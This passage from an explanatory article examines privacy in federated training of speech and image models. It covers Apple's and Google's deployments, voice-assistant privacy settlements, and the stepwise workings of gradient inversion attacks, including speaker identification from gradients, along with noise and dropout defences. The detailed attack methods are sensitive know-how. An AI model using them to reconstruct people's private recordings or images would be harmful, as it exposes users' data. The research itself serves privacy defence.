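The gain in speaker verification was small. The usual measure, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a stranger. It was 10.10% before the change, 9.95% with a classifier trained on limited central data, and 9.50% with one trained on people's devices, which made about one in 17 fewer errors than the original system.

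Unlike Google's engineers, Apple's engineers described their privacy protection in detail. Differential privacy uses a number called epsilon to limit what an output can reveal about one person. Roughly, seeing the output can change the odds of any guess about that person's data by a factor of at most e to the power of epsilon, so a smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. Granqvist and colleagues compared four arrangements in a simulation.

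| Where the noise goes | Epsilon | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 95.6% |
| Strong noise on each device | 2 | 82.1% |
| Noise added only by the server | 2 | 94.6% |
| Weak noise on each device, plus noise added by the server | 25.7 on the device, 2 at the server | 94.1% |

Granqvist and colleagues chose the last arrangement for real devices, with 5,000 users in each round. An epsilon of 2 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 7. An epsilon of 25.7 allows a factor of more than 100 billion, so the device's noise guarantees almost nothing against a server that can link an update to a person. They consider the choice reasonable because they assume that updates arrive anonymously and in shuffled order. Noise of this size may also still defeat practical attacks, since epsilon is a worst-case limit. The strong guarantee protects people from anyone who sees the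 finished model, but protection from Apple's own servers depends on how Apple runs them.

Without noise, the classifier was about 95% accurate at predicting a characteristic that Apple considered too sensitive to upload, using a wake phrase that lasts about a second. Apple did not publish how common each category was, so it is hard to judge how impressive that accuracy is.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider Apple system, which was presumably used for this training too. Users must have opted in to a data collection programme, and opting out erases the recordings stored on the device. Each application can keep a random sample of interactions, cap their number and delete them after a set number of days, which the paper doesn't give for any speech system. Users can see in their privacy settings what their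 device has sent.

Each device adds noise to its update and encrypts it with a key made for that round. Apple's aggregation service decrypts the updates in memory, in random order, and averages them. Apple did not use secure aggregation, whose overhead, as Paulik and colleagues note, grows with the square of the number of devices. Its service therefore briefly handles each person's noisy update unencrypted.

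The same system can improve speech recognition without sending any neural network updates. Apple's recogniser has about 30 settings that control how it uses personal information such as contact names. Devices try different settings on stored audio, use a word-confidence model to estimate the errors, and report only the scores. A few scores reveal far less to an attacker than millions of weights would. To check the final results, however, Apple had human graders listen to and transcribe several thousand anonymised requests. Apple's later work on training whole recognisers privately, by Pelikan and colleagues, was a simulation.

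### Learning from corrected dictation

Google has also trained a dictation model on phones. When a user fixes a mistake in a transcript, the phone has the audio, the wrong text and the right text, which together make a labelled example. Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023), in *The Gift of Feedback*, found that users often edit a transcript because they have changed their mind about what to say, and that training on all edits quickly ruined the model. They therefore kept only edited examples that contained one of 241 words the model was likely to get wrong, such as "mbappe" and "sumeru".

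Phones trained only the top 40 million of the model's 150 million weights. The word error rate on a test set built around the chosen words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. That test used synthetic voices, so the gain for real speakers may differ. The error rate on ordinary speech stayed at 4.4% once the engineers averaged the new weights with the old ones. A similar experiment with contact names cut the error rate from 5.7% to 5.4%.

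Choosing examples this way affects privacy because it concentrates training on rare words and names, which often reveal more about a person than the rest of a message. One variant also gave the rarest words extra weight in the loss, which would increase their effect on the update.

Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* covers dictation on the company's Android keyboard. Federated learning is on by default for dictation, unlike the "Hey Google" setting, which is off by default. The phone saves audio and transcripts, which the user can delete at any time, but Google gives no expiry date for them. People can separately donate snippets of up to 15 seconds, or 25 if they include silence or unrecognised sound. Google keeps these for up to 18 months, and reviewers may listen to them. Someone who declines to donate still contributes through federated learning unless they turn that off separately.

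### The recordings that companies still collect

Federated learning has only partly replaced central collection. Google says on a help page that it trains most of its speech models conventionally, by storing audio on its servers with users' explicit consent and having people annotate some of it. For models that run on its servers, it also uses "ephemeral learning", in which software trains the model on incoming audio held in short-term memory and deletes the audio within minutes. That audio leaves the device, although no person hears it.

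In 2019, journalists revealed that workers were listening to samples of recordings from Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. The news caused a scandal, and lawsuits followed. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) describes the claim that Siri recorded conversations without a "Hey, Siri!" or a button press, and that users did not know people reviewed the recordings. According to heise online's *Siri lawsuit*, Apple had trained its models on Siri recordings, which it later deleted.

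The court gave final approval to the settlement on 16 October 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. Payments began in January 2026. TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* reports that they are up to $20 per device, for at most five devices.

Google's case took longer. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a federal judge in California approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, seven years after the first complaint. The plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded people who had not said "Hey Google", partly to gather data for improving speech recognition, and that Google passed recordings to outside contractors. Google denies wrongdoing.

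About 1.49 million people filed claims. People who bought a device can expect $18 to $56, and people whose conversations the Assistant recorded by mistake can expect $2 to $10. The payments differ because buyers had stronger legal claims. In 2022 the court let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract but refused to let users with accidental recordings do the same. The law has so far offered very little to bystanders, whose complaint is about privacy and not a purchase.

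In Amazon's best-known case, the FTC and the US Department of Justice accused the company in 2023 of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon disputed the accusations but agreed to pay $25 million. It also faces a lawsuit under the Illinois biometric privacy law over the voiceprints that Alexa's Voice ID uses to recognise household members. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that a judge has certified a class of Illinois residents. As of early October 2026, the case had not settled, and mediation was due later that month.

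Amazon has also moved away from processing speech on the device. Some Echo owners could previously choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept most spoken requests on the speaker, though Alexa still uploaded audio for calls, messages and setting up a voice ID (*Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*). Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025) quotes an email in which the company said that its generative AI features rely on the cloud's processing power.

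SecurityWeek reports that the option Amazon removed worked on only three Echo models, in the US and in English, and that less than 0.03% of customers had turned it on. Amazon moved those customers to a setting that processes their recordings in the cloud without saving them. Training on the device would do little to protect the privacy of an Echo owner's requests, because the speaker has to upload the recordings to answer them.

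## Recovering photographs from gradients

Researchers first learned to recover training data from gradients by attacking image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Later attacks on speech draw heavily on that work.

### Why a gradient contains its input

In the one-weight model, an onlooker could find the private input by dividing one gradient by another. The same division works on a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Such a layer computes

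z = Wx + b

where x is the list of inputs, W is a grid of weights with one row per output, and b is a list of constants, called biases, with one per output. During training the device computes an error signal for each output, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for a row of weights is the error signal times x, and the gradient for the matching bias is the error signal alone. Dividing the first by the second leaves x.

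Suppose the input is x = (2, 3) and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradient is 0.5 × (2, 3) = (1, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1, 1.5) / 0.5 = (2, 3), which is exactly the input. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the label or the loss.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as at least one error signal is not zero. If the layer comes first, its input is the picture. But most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. The division then gives the attacker the condensed features that reach the last layer, and these still carry some information about the picture.

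Pictures are harder to recover from a batch of several. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that the division returns a weighted mix of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a second input, (4, 1), has an error signal of 1.5 at the same output. The two weight gradients add up to (7, 3) and the two bias gradients to 2. Dividing gives (3.5, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. An attacker who sees only this mix cannot tell which inputs produced it.

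The last layer's gradient also reveals the label. With the usual loss, the error signal at each output is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the signals are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative signal, and in most networks its row of the weight gradient is negative too. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used this rule to find the correct label every time on three image datasets, compared with 79% to 90% of the time for an earlier method. The rule needs the gradient of a single example, and it does not apply directly to a spoken sentence, which has no single label.

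### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a way to attack networks that have no convenient first layer. The attacker, who has the model and a client's gradient, searches for a picture that would have produced that gradient:

1. Fill a made-up picture and a made-up label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute their gradient.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the real one.
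4. Work out how the distance depends on each pixel and each label value, and move all of them a little in the direction that shrinks it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the distance stops falling.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the x′ and y′ that minimise

‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

where ∇W is the real gradient and ∇W(x′, y′) is the gradient of the made-up example.

The one-weight model shows the search on a small scale. Its real gradients were −3 for the weight and −1 for the bias. A guess of x = 1 and t = 1 gives gradients of −1 and −1, a squared distance of 4 from the real ones. A guess of x = 2 and t = 2 gives −4 and −2, a squared distance of 2. The distance is zero at x = 3 and t = 2, which are the private values.

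Zhu and colleagues recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, and small photographs of objects and faces that were almost identical to the originals. They also recovered three sentences nearly word for word from a language model's gradients. Their settings favored the attacker. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the image network used smooth activation functions instead of the usual ones because the search needs second derivatives. Batches were no larger than eight, and bigger batches took longer to attack.

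Geiping and colleagues set out to attack more ordinary networks a year later. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has got, while its direction carries the information about the picture. They therefore matched directions only, minimising

1 − cos(∇W(x′), ∇W) + α TV(x′), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, so (−3, −1) and (−6, −2) count as a perfect match. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets its weight. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so this term penalises speckled pictures. The attack treats the label as known, because an attacker can work it out first.

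The usual score for a reconstruction is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At 20 dB the typical pixel is off by 10% of the full brightness range, and at 10 dB by about 32%. On a small, untrained network of the kind Zhu and colleagues attacked, the squared distance reached 46 dB and the new method 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, the squared distance reached only 7 dB, while the new method reached 14 dB and produced recognisable pictures.

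Geiping and colleagues also recovered full-size photographs from a trained 152-layer network. The quality varied. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Objects were often out of position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. From the averaged gradient of 100 small pictures, they recovered only a handful that a person could recognise.

Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest as baselines that newer methods outperform, but most attacks that don't require the network to have special properties are still based on gradient matching.

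### Why pictures suit the attacker

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker can move any value that falls outside it back into range at every step of the reconstruction. The normalised coefficients that many speech models use as input have no such limits. An image classifier also usually takes pictures of one size, so the attacker knows how many values to recover, whereas an utterance may last one second or thirty. The classifier takes the pixels directly as input, and each picture has one label, which the attacker can often work out from the gradients before starting the reconstruction.

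Attackers also know what pictures generally look like. The total variation term is the simplest use of this knowledge, but it helped little in a test by Geiping and colleagues. Removing it from an attack on small pictures lowered reconstruction quality by less than 0.2 dB, while going back to the squared distance lowered it by 5 dB. A stronger version uses an image generator trained on public photographs, and the attacker searches over the generator's short input code instead of over the pixels. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that this shrinks the search considerably.

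A generator can also make an attack look better than it is. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, ran one such attack with random noise in place of the real gradient. It still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object when they supplied the label, so the attack had revealed little beyond the label. The same doubt applies to any attack on speech that uses a speech generator, because the fluency of the audio may come from the generator rather than the gradient.

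Geiping and colleagues suggested that image classification might be especially vulnerable because pictures have so much structure, image networks are large, and one person may own relatively few images. Speech inputs can be much smaller, however. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, about 150 times as many as the grid for a one-second command in the keyword model of Li and colleagues. Guo and colleagues derive a limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values per picture, so a short recording should in this respect be easier to recover.

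### The dispute over realism

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) objected that the attack by Geiping and colleagues relied on two strong, unstated assumptions: that the attacker knows the labels, and that the attacker knows certain statistics of the client's batch, which many image networks use to rescale their internal values. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) tested clients that update these statistics as they train, as real ones do, and concluded that earlier work had "likely exaggerated the risks". It found that with ordinary batch sizes and numbers of local steps, an attacker would struggle to recover any picture in most cases.

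Guo and colleagues repeated the test more widely, using the attack by Geiping and colleagues on sets of 64 pictures. The attack did worse with larger batches, larger pictures and trained models. Gradients from a trained model resemble one another more, which makes it harder to tell which picture produced them. The attack also did worse when labels repeated. In a batch of four, the score fell from 22 dB when all the labels differed to 14 dB when all four were the same. This could matter for keyword spotting, where one phone may hold dozens of recordings of the same phrase.

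Guo and colleagues also tested federated averaging. When the server treated the total change as a single gradient, the score stayed between about 10 and 12 dB. When it had the client's settings and simulated the training exactly, the score rose to 11.5 to 15 dB, which they still call unsatisfactory. They conclude that gradient matching is the most practical kind of attack but that its actual threat is limited.

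Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that the gradient usually contains enough information to determine the input, and that older attacks fail because their search gets stuck. In one test on a single small picture, an older attack stopped when the gradient of its reconstruction was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true gradient. Adding visible noise to the true picture moved its gradient by less than 0.1, so the search had stopped well short of a match. The paper's own attack, FedLeak, matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, and it checks the slope a little way ahead before each step to avoid overshooting.

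They then surveyed published federated systems and software to decide what a realistic test should look like. They settled on batches of 16 to 64, networks that start from already trained weights, and up to 12 local steps. The hardest set of pictures showed lung and colon tissue under a microscope. With batches of 16, the results were:

| Local steps before the client reports | FedLeak | The attack by Geiping and colleagues |
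|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 dB | 8.8 dB |
| 4 | 15.6 dB | 8.5 dB |
| 12 | 13.6 dB | 8.6 dB |

In the 12-step setting, three volunteers compared FedLeak's reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% showed much the same thing, versus 0.35% for the best rival method.

The two 2025 papers seem to disagree largely about what counts as a breach. Guo and colleagues regard a score of 15 dB as a failed attack, while Fan and colleagues regard 13.6 dB as a serious leak, though scores on different sets of pictures aren't strictly comparable. Average scores are a poor guide to privacy because if one picture in five is recognisable, the people in those pictures have lost their privacy, however blurry the other four are.

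Results also conflict for large networks. Guo and colleagues found deeper networks so much harder to attack that a single picture in a 50-layer network was safer than a batch of 64 in an 18-layer one. Fan and colleagues found that going from 10 layers to 34 improved their attack by 1 to 2 dB. Both could be right. A larger network's gradient contains more numbers about each picture, but it also makes the search for the picture harder, and a better search method can use the extra numbers. If so, the protection that comes from a harder search may not last as search methods improve.

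Some findings still favour the defender. Fan and colleagues report that FedLeak became ineffective once the server could see only the sum of three clients' updates, which covered 576 pictures. Guo and colleagues found that attacks worked on small pictures but failed on large ones when clients trained only a small set of weights added to a large pretrained model, an increasingly common practice. Valadi and colleagues' doubts about modern image networks also still hold for attackers without a generator, at least until someone tests the newer search methods on those networks.

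### Exact recovery of whole batches

An attacker who recovers a fifth or a tenth of the pictures must also work out which ones are right. A person can often tell by looking at a photograph, but Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Guessing* that this fails for rows of numbers such as income records, where a wrong reconstruction looks as plausible as a right one. A newer family of attacks recovers inputs exactly, and some of them let the attacker prove that a recovered input is exact.

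These attacks also use the division from the fully connected layer, and try to separate the pictures in a batch. They rely on ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. When a picture produces a negative value at an output, the error signal there is also zero. Roughly half of these signals are zero in an untrained network.

*SPEAR* (2024) introduced the first attack that lets an honest-but-curious server recover whole batches exactly. The weight gradient of the first layer is the product of a matrix of error signals and a matrix of images. There are infinitely many ways to split the gradient into two such matrices, but the true error signals contain many zeros, and a wrong split almost never produces as many. The attacker therefore tries random splits until one does. The number of tries grows exponentially with the batch size, which limited the attack to batches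 of about 25 images. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaced the random tries with a guided search.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) borrows a method for rebuilding messages from incomplete transmissions. When an output responds to only one picture in the batch, the division gives that picture exactly. The attacker then computes the picture's gradient and subtracts it from the gradients of the other outputs. In the earlier example, suppose another output responds only to the first input and so reveals (2, 3). Subtracting that input's share, (1, 1.5) and 0.5, from the mixed gradients (7, 3) and 2 leaves (6, 1.5) and 1.5. Dividing these gives the second input, (4, 1). Each subtraction can expose more pictures. The same calculation recovers each picture's label and confirms that the picture is genuine, without access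 to the original data.

Diana and colleagues consider a malicious server that chooses the first layer's weights so that the layer's outputs divide the client's data into thin slices. An algebraic test shows when a slice contains a single record. An earlier attack of this kind recovered nearly 1,000 genuine records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false ones and could not tell the two apart. The new attack produced no false records in that experiment.

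| Attack | Server | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | Honest-but-curious | Batches of up to about 25 full-size photographs |
| *SPEAR++* | Honest-but-curious | All 100 test batches of 150 small pictures, but only 7% of batches of 210 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Honest-but-curious | 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious | All 2,048 income records held by one client, in 11 rounds |

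The best of these reconstructions have a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 100 dB, so they look identical to the originals. They also weaken the usual advice to rely on large batches for privacy, because they work on batches of 128 pictures, more than many clients would process at once.

All four attacks work best when the first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. Networks for tabular data often begin with such a layer, but good image classifiers rarely do. When the *SPEAR* attack targeted VGG16, an older image network with convolutional layers at the front, it recovered the features entering the first fully connected layer almost perfectly for batches of 16, but could rebuild the pictures from those features only approximately. Geiping and colleagues pointed out that a malicious server could get around the convolutional layers in some networks by setting their filters to pass the picture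 through unchanged. A client that inspected the weights would probably notice. Most of the results for the four attacks also come from a single gradient, not from many local steps.

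## Identifying the speaker from a single gradient

In April 2021, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues at Google and Boston University described the first gradient attack on speech in *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*. They used the gradient that a speech recogniser computes from one recording to identify the speaker. The attack ranked the right person first among 2,484 candidates for 34% of recordings, compared with 0.04% for random guessing. The experiment gave the attacker a lot of help, including the full transcript of each recording.

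The attack targeted DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with 47.3 million weights that outputs text one character at a time. Its input is 26 MFCCs for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a 1.2-second recording has 59 frames and about 1,500 values. Three fully connected layers process each frame, a recurrent layer carries information forwards and backwards along the recording, and two more fully connected layers produce the character probabilities. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings.

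### Why the image attacks did not carry over

Speech recordings can have any length and are labeled with whole sentences, unlike the images used to train a classifier. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so an attacker cannot try them all. Even a perfect gradient match yields only MFCCs, not the audio itself.

The loss function was a bigger obstacle. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that a transcript gives the characters someone said but not when they said each one. CTC handles this by adding up the probabilities of every possible timing.

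Suppose the word is "cat" and the recording has four frames. In each frame the model gives a probability to every letter and to an extra "blank" symbol, written here as a hyphen. To turn four symbols into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks. Seven sequences come out as "cat":

ccat, caat, catt, -cat, c-at, ca-t, cat-

(The blank also keeps genuine double letters apart. Without one between them, the two t's in "butter" would merge.)

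The probability of a sequence is the product of its four frame probabilities. The probability of "cat" is the sum over all seven sequences, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum. If the model gives c, a, t and the blank 0.25 each in every frame, each sequence has probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.004. The seven probabilities sum to about 0.027, so the loss is 3.6.

With 59 frames, about 61 million sequences spell "cat". Software uses the forward-backward algorithm to sum their probabilities frame by frame without listing them all. The algorithm also gives the gradient of the loss.

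Ordinary training needs only that slope. Gradient matching also needs a second derivative, because the attacker compares gradients, which are already slopes, and has to know how they change when the input changes. Dang and colleagues found it intractable to differentiate twice through the forward-backward algorithm, and the common software libraries had no ready-made way to do it.

### Searching by trial and error

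They replaced the second derivative with random trials. The distance to minimise is the one that Geiping and colleagues used for pictures, 1 minus the cosine between the real gradient and the made-up one. The attacker knows the transcript and the number of frames, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a grid of the right length with random values between −1 and 1.
2. Pick 128 random changes, each of which alters a single frame.
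3. Try each change separately: run the altered grid through the model with the known transcript, compute the gradient, and measure its distance from the real one.
4. Keep the changes that shortened the distance, add them together, and apply the total to the grid.
5. Go back to step 2.

The size of the changes starts at 1 and halves whenever 2,500 rounds bring little improvement. The search stops when it reaches 0.125.

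The one-weight model, with real gradients of −3 and −1, illustrates this. Suppose the attacker knows the target, t = 2, which stands in for the transcript. A guess of x = 2 gives gradients of −4 and −2, at a distance of 0.010 from the real ones. Changing the guess to x = 2.5 cuts the distance to 0.002, so the attacker keeps that change. Changing it to x = 1.5 instead raises the distance to 0.035, so the attacker rejects it. Repeated trials approach the true input, x = 3.

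Random changes are a crude way to search a space of 1,500 dimensions, but about 40% of them shortened the distance, according to the slides for Dang and colleagues' talk. Recovering the features of one 1.2-second recording, "you can't stay here", took about 20,000 rounds and three hours. At 128 trials a round, that meant computing roughly 2.6 million gradients.

To save computing time, they compared gradients only for the last layer, which has about 60,000 weights, or 1/800 of the model's total. That still gives about 40 gradient values for each unknown in a 1.2-second recording. They note that using lower layers as well might improve the reconstruction, so this version of the attack probably understates how much a gradient reveals.

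### From rebuilt features to a name

The attacker now has a grid of MFCCs and wants to know whose voice produced it. Dang and colleagues trained a second network, Deep Speaker, to compute a speaker embedding directly from MFCCs, so they didn't need to reconstruct the audio. They trained it on sets of three recordings, two from one person and one from someone else, to give the matching pair a cosine similarity at least 0.1 higher than that of a mismatched pair.

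They assumed that the attacker holds five other recordings of every candidate. They compared the embedding of the rebuilt grid with all five and ranked the 2,484 candidates by average score.

The test used 600 recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends, 100 from each half-second band between one and four seconds, with an average length of 2.5 seconds. Using the rebuilt features, the correct speaker ranked first for 34% of recordings and in the top five for 51%, compared with 42% and 57% using the original features.

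The modest 42% reflects the limits of Deep Speaker, which had only five recordings per person to learn from and short clips to identify. A stronger speaker model would probably raise both figures, so their ratio is a fairer measure of the reconstruction. The rebuilt features identified the speaker about 81% as often as the real ones did.

The setting may also make the speaker model look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. LibriSpeech readers recorded whole passages of books, so a person's five reference clips and the attacked clip probably share a microphone and a room, and the embeddings may partly match those instead of the voice. Someone comparing a phone recording made in a kitchen with a video posted online would not have that advantage. The list of candidates always included the true speaker. If it had not, the ranking would still have put someone first, and the experiment did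 not test how often an attacker would notice the error.

### Longer recordings, batches and local steps

The attack identified speakers less reliably from longer recordings, although people recognise a voice more easily from a longer sample. For recordings of one to two seconds, the rebuilt features identified the speaker almost as often as the originals did. For recordings of 3.5 to four seconds, the correct speaker ranked first only 24% of the time and in the top five 37% of the time. The search had to recover about 5,200 unknown values for a four-second recording, and it reconstructed the middle of long recordings least accurately. Dang and colleagues suspect that errors in earlier frames spread through the recurrent layer.

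The attacker could recover information about the speech even when it failed to identify the speaker. For one four-second, 20-word sentence, the ranking named the wrong person, but the reconstructed spectrogram still visibly resembled the original. A better speaker model or a longer search might have extracted more information from it.

Dang and colleagues then made the attack harder in two ways, using the 200 recordings between one and two seconds long. They averaged the gradients of several recordings, and they let the client take several training steps on one recording before sending its update.

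| What the attacker had | Right speaker ranked first | Right speaker in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The original features | 42% | 57% |
| Gradient of one recording | 40% | 55% |
| Average gradient of 2 recordings | 37% | 54% |
| Average gradient of 4 recordings | 19% | 31% |
| Average gradient of 8 recordings | 5% | 11% |
| Total change after 2 steps on one recording | 26.5% | 39.5% |
| Total change after 8 steps on one recording | 24.5% | 39% |

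The attack weakened quickly with larger batches, although 5% accuracy is still more than 100 times better than guessing. The attacker in these tests also knew the transcript and length of every recording in the batch, which is a strong assumption for eight utterances.

The results for local steps are less informative than they look. To save time, Dang and colleagues tried only eight random changes per round instead of 128, so part of the drop from 40% comes from a weaker search. They also set the client's step size to 0.00001, which barely moves the weights. Eight such steps on the same recording add up to almost eight times a single gradient, and the cosine doesn't depend on scale. A phone that trains on dozens of different recordings at a normal step size sends an update that is much harder to untangle. Google's phones took up to 640 steps per round for "Hey Google", far more than in any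 of these tests.

### What the attacker has to know

The attack depends most on having the true transcript. Dang and colleagues took 20 short recordings whose speakers they had already placed in the top five, and repeated the attack four times on each with random transcripts of the right length. The right speaker never reached the top five, and the final distance between the gradients was 2,000 to 3,400 times larger than with the true transcript.

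An attacker could use that failure. With a list of likely phrases, such as common commands or song titles, they could run the search on each one and keep the phrase with the smallest distance, which would reveal both the words and the speaker. This works only for speech that is easy to guess. For free dictation, the attacker would first have to get the words from the gradient some other way, as later attacks do.

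Knowing the length matters less. Given the exact number of frames, the attack ranked the right speaker first for 18 of the same 20 recordings. This fell to 12 when the estimate was one frame too long and to seven when it was ten frames too long. Underestimates did more harm, with only four correct at ten frames too short. When the estimate was double or half the true length, none were correct. The distance also grew as the estimate got worse, so an attacker could try several lengths and keep the one with the smallest distance, though each length would need a full search.

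Dang and colleagues used a network with random weights, but companies usually start federated training from a model that already works. Google, for instance, adjusted the top layers of a finished dictation model on users' phones. Guo and colleagues found that matching gradients of images gets harder once a model has been trained. The same may hold for speech, but Dang and colleagues did not test this.

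Each recording took three to six hours on one Tesla V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, so the whole set of 600 would take one chip 75 to 150 days. That much computing time rules out casual snooping on everybody, but it would not stop a company or government interested in a particular person, and newer chips are faster.

Identifying the speaker also helps some attackers more than others. A server that receives updates directly from phones may know which account each one came from. In that case, the attack adds little if the speaker is the phone's owner, but more if the speaker is a guest or a child. The attack could also undo the anonymity that some systems rely on. Apple justified adding only weak noise on the device on the grounds that updates arrive anonymously and in shuffled order. A voice recovered from an anonymous update could link the update to a person if the attacker has samples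 of that person's speech, which a company that runs a voice assistant may well have.

### Noise

Dang and colleagues tested two changes to training that might stop the attack. One was the standard method for differential privacy, which clips each gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise to every value.

Clipping alone does not protect against this attack, because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction, and the attack uses only the direction. The clipping that Google applied to its "Hey Google" updates would therefore not have hindered such an attack.

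Adding noise changes the gradient's direction. Dang and colleagues clipped gradients to a maximum length of 100 and set the noise level as a fraction of that length. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The table below gives identification results from attacks on the untrained network and word error rates (WER) for models trained with each method.

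| Training method | Right speaker ranked first | In the top five | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 51.0% | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 21.5% | 34.8% | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| Noise, 0.0005 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 39.4% |
| Noise, 0.001 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 19.6% | 45.3% |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 11.9% | 28.2% |
| Dropout, 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 25.6% |
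| Dropout, 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 27.1% |

Noise strong enough to bring speaker identification close to zero nearly doubled the error rate on clean speech. Even the weakest noise raised the error rate from 10.5% to 14.9%, and the attack still identified the right speaker more than a fifth of the time.

At a clipping length of 100, even a noise level of 0.001 adds a random value of typical size 0.1 to each of the gradient's 47.3 million numbers. Together, these random values have a length of about 690, nearly seven times that of the clipped gradient. The recogniser can still learn because averaging over many examples cancels much of the noise. Dang and colleagues averaged over batches of 16. A federated round with thousands of phones would cancel more, so accuracy might fall less in a large deployment.

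The noise stopped the attack by Dang and colleagues, but it gives no meaningful formal guarantee against a better one. They describe the differential privacy bounds at these noise levels as "near-vacuous".

### Dropout

Dropout seems to offer a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Engineers already use it to stop a network from memorising its training data. At each training step, it sets a random share of a layer's units to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. At a rate of 0.2, the attack never ranked the right speaker first in 600 attempts, and the recogniser made fewer errors than it did without dropout. At 0.1, identification was below 1%, and the recogniser's error rate rose by 1.4 percentage points on clean speech but did not rise on harder speech. This rate also kept identification to 1% or 2% when the attacker had gradients averaged over two recordings or summed over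 eight training steps.

Dropout works as a defense because the attacker and the client no longer run the same network. The client's gradient depends on which units were off, a pattern called the dropout mask, and the client never sends the mask. If the attacker computes gradients for guessed recordings using the full network, even the true recording would not produce a matching gradient.

In a simple network with one input, the attacker can often read the dropout mask from the gradient, because all the entries for a unit that was off are zero. DeepSpeech applies the same layer to every frame and typically draws a new mask each time. The gradient adds up the contributions of all frames, and a unit that is off in frame 12 may be on in frame 13, so hardly any entry is exactly zero.

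Suppose a weight receives an input of 3 in one frame and 5 in the next, with an error signal of 1 both times. Without dropout, its gradient is 3 + 5 = 8. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the software doubles the inputs it keeps. If the unit is off in the first frame, the gradient is 2 × 5 = 10. Inputs of 2 and 3 with the unit on in both frames would also give 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10, so an attacker who sees only this gradient can't tell the two cases apart.

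### Attacks that learn the masks

All of this protects against an attacker who ignores the masks. Researchers working on images and text have since built attacks that estimate them.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, treated the dropout masks as additional unknowns to solve for. They started with a random mask for each layer, let its on/off switches take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusted them together with the made-up picture. Since the attacker knows the model, including its dropout rate, the method also penalised masks that switched off too many or too few units.

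They measured success by structural similarity, where 1 means the pictures are identical. On full-size photographs and a Vision Transformer, a dropout rate of 0.1 cut the score of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 0.56 to 0.01, a drop about as complete as the one in speech. Learning the masks raised the score to 0.72, higher than without dropout. They think the right masks help because the zeros in the gradient then match automatically, which leaves fewer values to fit.

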